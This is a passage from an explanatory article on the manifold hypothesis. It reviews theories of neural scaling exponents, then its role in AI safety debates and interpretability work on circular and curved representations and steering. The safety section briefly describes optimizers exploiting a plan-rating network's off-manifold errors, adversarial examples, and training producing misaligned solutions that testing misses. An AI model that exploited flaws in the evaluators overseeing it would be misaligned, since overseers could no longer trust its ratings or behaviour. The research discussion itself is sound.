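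Part of the change may come from the fitting method. Kaplan and colleagues' formula has no term for irreducible loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving it out can lower a fitted exponent by more than half. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) instead attributes the low exponent to large models that had too little training. It also derives d = 2/α rather than 4/α, which gives a dimension of about 5.7 for the Chinchilla data. The implied dimension can be 5.7, 11.5 or 53 depending on the fit and the formula, so it is weak evidence about the geometry of language.

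### From model size to dataset size

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extends the theory to the number of training examples, n. The nearest example is typically about n^(−1/d) away, so if a large network interpolates between examples with nearly flat pieces, its squared error shrinks as n^(−4/d). The classical rate for smoothness s = 2 is slightly slower, n^(−4/(4+d)), because it allows for noise in the answers.

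Bahri and colleagues call this regime resolution-limited, because one resource is plentiful and the other limits how finely the network can resolve the manifold. In the variance-limited regime, the loss is approaching the best value that the scarcer resource allows. For instance, as a small network gets more data, the random differences between training sets average out, and the excess loss falls as 1/n. When a very wide network trained on a small fixed dataset is made wider still, the excess falls as 1/width. Both exponents are 1 whatever the dimension of the data. Bahri and colleagues confirmed them on several datasets and architectures, but the resolution-limited regime is closer to how people train large models.

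In that regime, teacher–student experiments again matched 4/d, while the relationship on standard image datasets was "less clear". In two other experiments, merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories had no visible effect on the exponent, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images had a strong effect. This supports the idea that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the labels. It is harder to reconcile with a manifold that contains only task-relevant features, since a coarser task should need fewer of them.

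Rohin Shah, then at DeepMind, summarized both papers in the Alignment Newsletter and considered them a solid attempt at a theory of scaling. He thought any such theory has to assume that reality is simple in some way, and that a low-dimensional manifold is a natural first assumption, though unlikely to capture everything. He warned that results from teacher–student experiments might not carry over to real tasks, but thought the results of the more realistic experiments still supported the theory, though less cleanly.

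### Other routes to a power law

A smooth manifold is only one possible source of a scaling law. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) starts from the data's covariance, which measures how strongly each pair of input numbers varies together. The covariance determines how much the data varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. In natural datasets these variances tend to fall as a power law, so there is always another direction, with slightly less variance, left to learn.

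Their model computes fixed random functions of the input, and training adjusts only how the model combines them. Each extra function or training example lets the model capture about one more direction. If the i-th largest variance is proportional to i^(−(1+α)), the loss falls as a power law with exponent α. The power law ends when the number of functions or training examples reaches M, the number of directions.

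This account overlaps with the manifold theory. Bahri and colleagues show that smooth functions on a d-dimensional manifold produce a power-law spectrum whose exponent depends on d. In Maloney and colleagues' simulated data, the dimension estimated from nearest neighbours was likewise proportional to 1/α, but it did not depend on M. Data that varies in very many directions can therefore produce a low estimate of d, and even a good match between d and α.

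Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks learn discrete skills, or "quanta", starting with the most frequently used. If the frequency of the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(1+α)), the combined frequency of all skills after the first n falls as n^(−α). If the number of skills a network can learn is also proportional to its size, its loss follows a power law in size. This explanation doesn't require the data to lie on a manifold. Michaud and colleagues tentatively found skill frequencies in language models that roughly matched the measured exponent. However, Barkeshli and colleagues refitted the same loss data with an irreducible term and got nearly twice the exponent. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skill frequencies instead of assuming it, as one regime of a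 broader model.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looks at the network's width, m, the number of values it uses to represent each token. A language model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features must overlap. This is called superposition. When many directions share m dimensions as evenly as possible, their squared overlaps are about 1/m. In a toy model, the resulting loss also falls as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies, unless a few features are much more common than the rest.

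Liu and colleagues fitted a width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 to four families of open language models. For the Chinchilla models, where N grows roughly as m^2.52, a width exponent of 1 would mean α ≈ 0.40, close to the fitted 0.35. The match is better than the manifold theory's but indirect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, notes that the measured overlaps concern the model's output layer and don't identify what drives the loss elsewhere in the network. Liu and colleagues suspect that errors in the other layers might scale more like a fit to a manifold.

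Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that the exponents of current language models hardly depend on the data. They add a second term for errors that fall as 1/depth. In a network whose width and depth grow together, N grows as the cube of the width, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3). On this view, 4/α would be about 12 for a wide range of datasets and could not be used to estimate their dimension. The data would affect only the size of the loss, through constants like A.

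### Scaling laws without an obvious manifold

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether data needs any special structure for the loss to follow a power law. They generated a random graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 links, then trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next node in random walks across it. Neither the graph nor the walks contain power laws, and the data is a sequence of discrete symbols with "no obvious data manifold". The loss still followed a power law in both model size and dataset size, and a power law fitted the results much better than an exponential curve did.

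They then trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic text. The simplest text came from a bigram model, which picks each token using only the one before it. They also used text generated by one-layer and two-layer transformers.

| Training data | Model-size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Bigram model of English | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
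| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Natural text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

These results count against any theory in which a power law in the loss must come from one in the data. They are also hard to reconcile with a single fixed exponent, although Liu and Gore's argument concerns sharply peaked predictions and may not apply to random walks, which usually have many equally likely next steps.

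Sharma and Kaplan's theory could be defended on the grounds that a transformer represents nodes as points in a continuous space, so a manifold could form in its activations even if the data has none. For the random walks, the formula would require that manifold to have a dimension of at least 3.9. Measuring the activations could test this, but the network would have created any manifold found there.

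The exponent depends on more than the data. With a different rule for setting initial weights and learning rates as width grows, the model-size exponent for natural text was 0.35 instead of 0.50. Those runs also used longer contexts and larger batches, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Even so, the implied dimension of the same text rises from 8 to about 11.

### Predicting the exponent from text

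Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how loss falls with the amount of training text, using two properties of the text:

- γ describes how much context helps. The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, approaches its final value as n^(−γ).
- β describes how quickly correlations fade. The strongest correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β).

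With P training tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is about P^(−1/2). A correlation at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise, so the longest usable context grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the network quickly learns to use everything within that range, the remaining reducible loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Dataset | γ | β | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
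| TinyStories (short synthetic stories) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The formula has no free parameters to fit to the scaling curve. Cagnetta and colleagues compared its predictions with 95% confidence intervals for the measured exponents, which depend on how much of the curve one fits. On WikiText, the measured and predicted ranges overlapped even when the fit used all eight points. On TinyStories, they overlapped for fits to as many as ten of the first twelve points. This test is more demanding than the inequality for GPT-2, because either a steeper or a shallower curve would have contradicted the prediction.

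The experiments cover useful contexts of only a few tens of tokens. Liu and Gore note that language models follow a steeper curve later in training, with an exponent near 1/3, and suggest that the two theories may describe different stages. Cagnetta and colleagues expect their assumption of fast learning to fail for shallow networks, so their theory partly assumes the success of deep networks.

Their theory explains how much structure a given amount of text reveals, whereas Sharma and Kaplan's original law explains how much of that structure a network of a given size can capture, so the two don't compete directly. The exponents for data and model size are equal in Bahri and colleagues' linear models but differ in most of Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments, so correctly predicting one exponent is not evidence for a theory of the other.

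### Loss curves and capabilities

Even a correct theory of the exponent might explain little about what large models can do. Maloney and colleagues' model produces scaling laws with random features, so a smooth fall in loss doesn't show that a network has learned useful representations. It also doesn't show when a particular ability will appear. In Michaud and colleagues' theory, a model can acquire individual skills suddenly while its average over many skills improves smoothly.

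A stronger version of this argument is that the covariance of the data alone determines the exponent, and that a model's capabilities come entirely from structure the covariance doesn't capture. Barkeshli and colleagues' random walks undermine the usual reason for believing this, because they produce a power-law loss without a power-law spectrum. They don't refute the claim, because the frequencies of adjacent pairs fully determine a random walk, so there is no further structure that could affect the exponent.

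The text experiments are more informative. The bigram model reproduces the frequencies of adjacent tokens in real text, apart from rare pairs, yet its model-size exponent is about twice that of real text. Correlations between more distant tokens also differ, so the full covariance might explain the gap. But the covariance could not explain an exponent that changes with the training setup while the text stays the same. Cagnetta and colleagues' formula also needs γ, which depends on whole contexts as well as pairs of tokens.

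The narrower point about capabilities doesn't depend on the claim about covariance. A transformer trained on random walks on a graph also improves along a power law, and it only has to learn a table of which nodes follow which.

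## How is the hypothesis used in debates about AI safety and interpretability?

People also use the manifold hypothesis to argue about what deep learning can never do, how AI systems might fail, and how to understand their internal workings. In arguments about the limits and safety of deep learning, "manifold" usually means the data manifold, which a network's inputs lie near. But in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, it means a representation manifold, which is the curve or surface that a network's activations form as one concept varies.

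### Interpolation and novel tasks

François Chollet, the creator of the software library Keras, argued in the Keras blog post *The limitations of deep learning* (2017) that more layers and more data would not produce reasoning or long-term planning. He compared the input data to a crumpled paper ball and a network to a person uncrumpling it, with each layer making one simple movement. Training by gradient descent requires the whole transformation to be smooth. Chollet concluded that a network can only map one data manifold onto another, and only if a learnable continuous map exists and the training data covers the input manifold densely. He thought most programs fail these conditions.

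Chollet calls what networks do "local generalization". He wrote that a network might need millions of trial launches to land a rocket on the Moon, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few. He later described local generalization as interpolation, in which a network fills the gaps between its training examples.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun objected to this description in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021). They count a new point as interpolation only if it lies in the convex hull of the training data (the set of all weighted averages of its points). In high dimensions, almost no new point does. If points are scattered evenly through a d-dimensional ball, a new one is likely to fall inside the hull only after roughly 2^(d/2)/d examples, or about 10^13 for d = 100. Networks generalize from far fewer examples, so interpolation in this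 sense can't explain their success.

Chollet answered that he means interpolation on the manifold, not in pixel space. For example, the convex hull of any finite set of points on a circle is a polygon. Every new point on the circle lies outside that polygon but still between two neighbours along the curve. The convex-hull result therefore doesn't refute Chollet's claim, but his answer makes the claim harder to test. One would have to know which manifold the network has learned and how densely the training data covers it to decide whether a new task requires more than interpolation. Without that knowledge, one can describe any success as interpolation after the fact.

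Some of his specific predictions have proved wrong. In 2017 he wrote that no amount of data would let a deep learning model turn product descriptions into working code, but language models now do this routinely.

Chollet also built a direct test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) of 2019, in which each puzzle follows an unfamiliar rule. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, GPT-4.5 scored about 10% and people score above 95%, which he took as evidence that making models larger doesn't by itself give them flexible intelligence. A specialized version of OpenAI's o3 did match human scores. Chollet credited test-time adaptation, in which a system works out a new solution for each problem instead of applying a fixed mapping.

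The o3 result counts against the claim that novel tasks are out of reach for systems built on deep networks. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that a network can't solve such tasks in a single pass, because o3 reasons in steps before it answers. The contrast with GPT-4.5 also suggests that performance on ARC depends on more than model size, which fits Chollet's later view. But Chollet expected progress to come from combining networks with a separate search over programs. If networks can learn to adapt through training, the need for adaptation is not a limit on deep learning. The success of adaptation also doesn't support the geometric argument, since adaptation could help whether or not the data lies on a manifold.

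### Errors off the manifold and on it

A network's behavior off the data manifold may not matter in ordinary use, but it becomes a safety problem if another system searches for inputs that the network rates highly. Suppose a network rates how good plans look, and is almost always right about plans that people would propose. Davis (2024) warns in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* that a powerful search for the highest-rated plan may find one that the network badly overrates.

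Image classifiers are already vulnerable to adversarial examples, images that look normal to people but that the network misclassifies. An attacker can make one by calculating which small change to each pixel would most increase the network's loss, then applying those changes.

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) uses the data manifold to explain adversarial examples. A network has to place a decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, between classes such as cats and dogs. Shamir and colleagues argue that training first brings the boundary close to the manifold and then adds shallow dimples, so that it passes just to one side of the cat images and just to the other side of the dog images. A small step away from the manifold can then cross the boundary, while a step along the manifold usually has to be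 much larger to cross it. If this is right, low intrinsic dimension makes the problem worse in one respect. With an intrinsic dimension of 43, ImageNet photographs would leave more than 150,000 directions in which the training data does little to determine where the boundary should be.

Ilyas and colleagues propose instead that adversarial changes exploit real patterns that help predict the class but that people don't notice, an explanation Davis also discusses. In one experiment, they trained a network only on adversarial examples, such as images of birds altered to be classified as bicycles and labelled as bicycles. The network still performed well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have contained useful information about the classes they were labelled as.

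Errors can also occur on the manifold. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After a million training examples, it made no errors on 10 million new points. Yet its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that crossed one sphere or the other along most of its axes, so the network misclassified some points on the spheres.

In high dimensions, a tiny region of error can be close to almost every point. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap covering one ten-millionth of the surface is about 0.23 from a typical point, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. In 20 dimensions, a cap covering the same share is about 1.0 away. A low intrinsic dimension can therefore protect against nearby errors on the manifold, but it also leaves more directions off the manifold unconstrained.

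Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed in 2018 about whether better training could remove such errors. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in the learned function that no feasible amount of computing power would remove. Christiano guessed that handling every small change correctly takes a larger network and more data than handling most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

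In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the loss, and the network trains on the altered image. This extends the training data from the manifold to a thin layer around it. Madry and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way. Changes large enough to make it misclassify an image often looked meaningful to people, such as removing part of a 9's loop to make a 4 or a 7.

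Gaziv and colleagues tested whether image changes that fool classifiers also affect people. They trained classifiers to resist changes of size up to 10, then searched for changes of size up to 30 that would fool them. For comparison, two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes they found also altered the judgments of people who saw the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of size 30 had no effect. Davis tentatively takes this as evidence for Christiano's view.

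The result covers only a region close to natural images, and a strong optimizer might search far outside it. A reply to Davis adds that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and a correct label for each altered input. A small change to a photograph rarely changes its correct label, but no similar rule exists for the plans of a superintelligent system. People can't reliably label every case either, since Gaziv and colleagues' images mislead them too.

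Ordinary inputs from a new setting can also reveal differences between networks that didn't show up in training. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers differently, and so behave differently on other data. They conclude that standard testing can't give adequate assurance about widely deployed, general systems. Most alignment methods, including training on human feedback, work by changing the data a model learns from, so they have the same weakness.

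Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also use singular learning theory to argue that training might produce a simple but misaligned solution instead of an aligned one that fits the data better. This argument is more speculative, because it assumes that gradient descent tends towards solutions similar to those favoured in Bayesian learning. The argument about equal performance doesn't depend on that assumption or on the data being low-dimensional. In fact, the researchers expect the structure that networks learn from the world to be largely algorithmic.

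### Concepts as directions or curves

Interpretability researchers have often assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that an activation is a sum of a few such directions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found exceptions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, as do those for the months.

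A two-dimensional picture does not prove that a concept needs two dimensions. Engels and colleagues call a representation reducible if it splits into statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that never occur together, such as dog breeds. A circle cannot be split in either way because its two coordinates constrain each other. Engels and colleagues also found calendar arithmetic tasks in which Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles.

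Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out a longer mechanism. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text of fixed width. With 42 characters already on a 50-character line, for instance, "tin" fits and "aluminum" doesn't. The model does this in three steps:

1. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, combine the lengths of earlier tokens into a running character count. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation.
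2. The width of the previous line lies on a similar curve. Other attention heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width, which produces a strong signal near the end of a line. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone can give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters.
3. The number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces near the end of the network. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't.

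Replacing the part of the activation that encodes the count with the average for another count changed the model's decision about whether to break the line, so the curve plays a causal role. A straight line would work poorly because counts along it would be too close together to distinguish unless the activations became very large, and the model could not rotate one line against another to find a match at a particular offset. A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of activations, still achieves an R² of 0.985, so accurate linear prediction doesn't show that a representation is a straight line.

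It is less certain that the weekday circle is a manifold, because it may not be continuous. Chris Olah suggested in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence of continuity. Engels and colleagues did find that times of day shifted the activations towards neighbouring days.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced these shifts but found that phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving Llama 3.1 8B's activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move in a direction away from the circle changed it by one to two hours. Uncertainty between two days mostly moved activations inward along one day's spoke, rather than into the gap between the days.

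These results suggest seven separate states arranged in a circle, and a smooth curve fitted through seven points is not by itself evidence of a manifold. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are a discrete concept to begin with, so colours or other continuously varying concepts may behave differently.

### Sparse autoencoders and steering

A sparse autoencoder breaks each activation into a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. A single direction can't follow a curve, so the autoencoder may cover the curve with many features that each respond to one section of it. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve that orders words by how closely they rhyme with "-ore". An autoencoder split this curve into 23 features, and labels such as "words beginning with 'Hor'" hide the pattern the features share.

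Splitting can also use up features that might have represented other concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, suppose that the i-th most common concept has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that assigning n features to a concept reduces its loss to n^(−β). If β is smaller than α, the number of concepts that N features cover grows only as

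N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, ten times as many features would cover only 5.4 times as many concepts. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts because a single common manifold took up so many of the features.

Nobody knows whether real autoencoders are in this regime. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath let the points of a toy manifold vary in distance from the origin, extra features soon stopped helping and the autoencoder didn't tile the manifold. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of splitting in Llama 3.1 8B, but no evidence of how many concepts the splitting displaces. Across five types of autoencoder, reconstructing a manifold took many more features than the dimension of the flat space containing it. Different features covered overlapping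 stretches of the manifold, so individual features described it incompletely even when the full set reconstructed the activations well.

Curvature also matters for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour. The usual method adds a vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. On the weekday circle, the midpoint between adjacent days is nine-tenths of the radius from the centre, close to natural activations, but the midpoint between days three apart is only about a fifth of the radius from the centre. In synthetic tests in *Curveball Steering* (2026), linear steering likewise became much worse at high curvature, especially when the steering was strong.

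*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) compared steering Llama 3.1 8B along straight paths and along fitted curves for weekdays, months, letters and ages. Along the curves, probability moved smoothly from one answer to the next. Straight paths made it jump between distant answers and produced outputs that were, on average, 2.8 times as far from the model's natural outputs as those produced along the curves.

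Wurgaft and colleagues found smooth changes when they steered at layer 28, close to the output, but Gupta and colleagues found that steering weekdays at layer 2 produced sudden steps. The smooth changes may therefore show only that similar activations near the output produce similar probabilities.

Mountain car, a simple simulation of a car in a valley, is a better test because the car's position is continuous. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next video frame and found that its activations formed a curve as the car's position changed. Moving the activations along the curve produced frames in which the car climbed smoothly. When they were moved in a straight line between the same endpoints, the car became blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to its destination. Goodfire adds that some straight paths cross another part of the curve, which makes the car appear at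 an unrelated position.

### What remains of the linear view

Linear methods don't require every concept to be one-dimensional. Olah argues that the important properties are that a model combines concepts by adding their representations and expresses intensity by scaling them. A circular representation can have both properties. Each point on the circle defines a direction with a fixed meaning, so researchers studying a circle of weekdays can still use a single vector for Tuesday. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in this broader sense, since each lies within a plane.

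*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the stronger claim, that every concept is a single direction, "almost certainly false", but it also cites repeated success in using single directions to predict and control sentiment, truthfulness and refusal. Such directions are useful for safety work even if they are only approximations.

Curves are also harder to find. Gurnee and colleagues say that fitting them takes a lot of researcher time and is straightforward only for known continuous variables. Bhalla and colleagues found some automatically, including a previously unknown curve for uncertainty in scientific measurements, by grouping autoencoder features that tend to activate together or exclude each other. They describe the method as a workaround, because features that respond to several concepts make the groups unreliable.

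### From concepts back to data

Finding curves inside a model does not show that its training data is low-dimensional. Researchers usually find these curves by varying one concept at a time and averaging over everything else, and the averages can trace a curve even if the full data is high-dimensional. Gupta and colleagues found that in natural text, activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 of the radius of the circle the weekdays form, while adjacent days were 0.90 of the radius apart. Most of this scatter came from the surrounding words.

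Several concepts can occur together, so Bhalla and colleagues model each activation as a sum of points on several manifolds. If thirty one-dimensional concepts vary independently in separate directions, the sum varies in thirty dimensions, and another passage may involve thirty different concepts. A model's activations as a whole can therefore have a high dimension, or no single dimension, even when each concept lies on a simple curve. Robinson and colleagues found that token embeddings have no single dimension.
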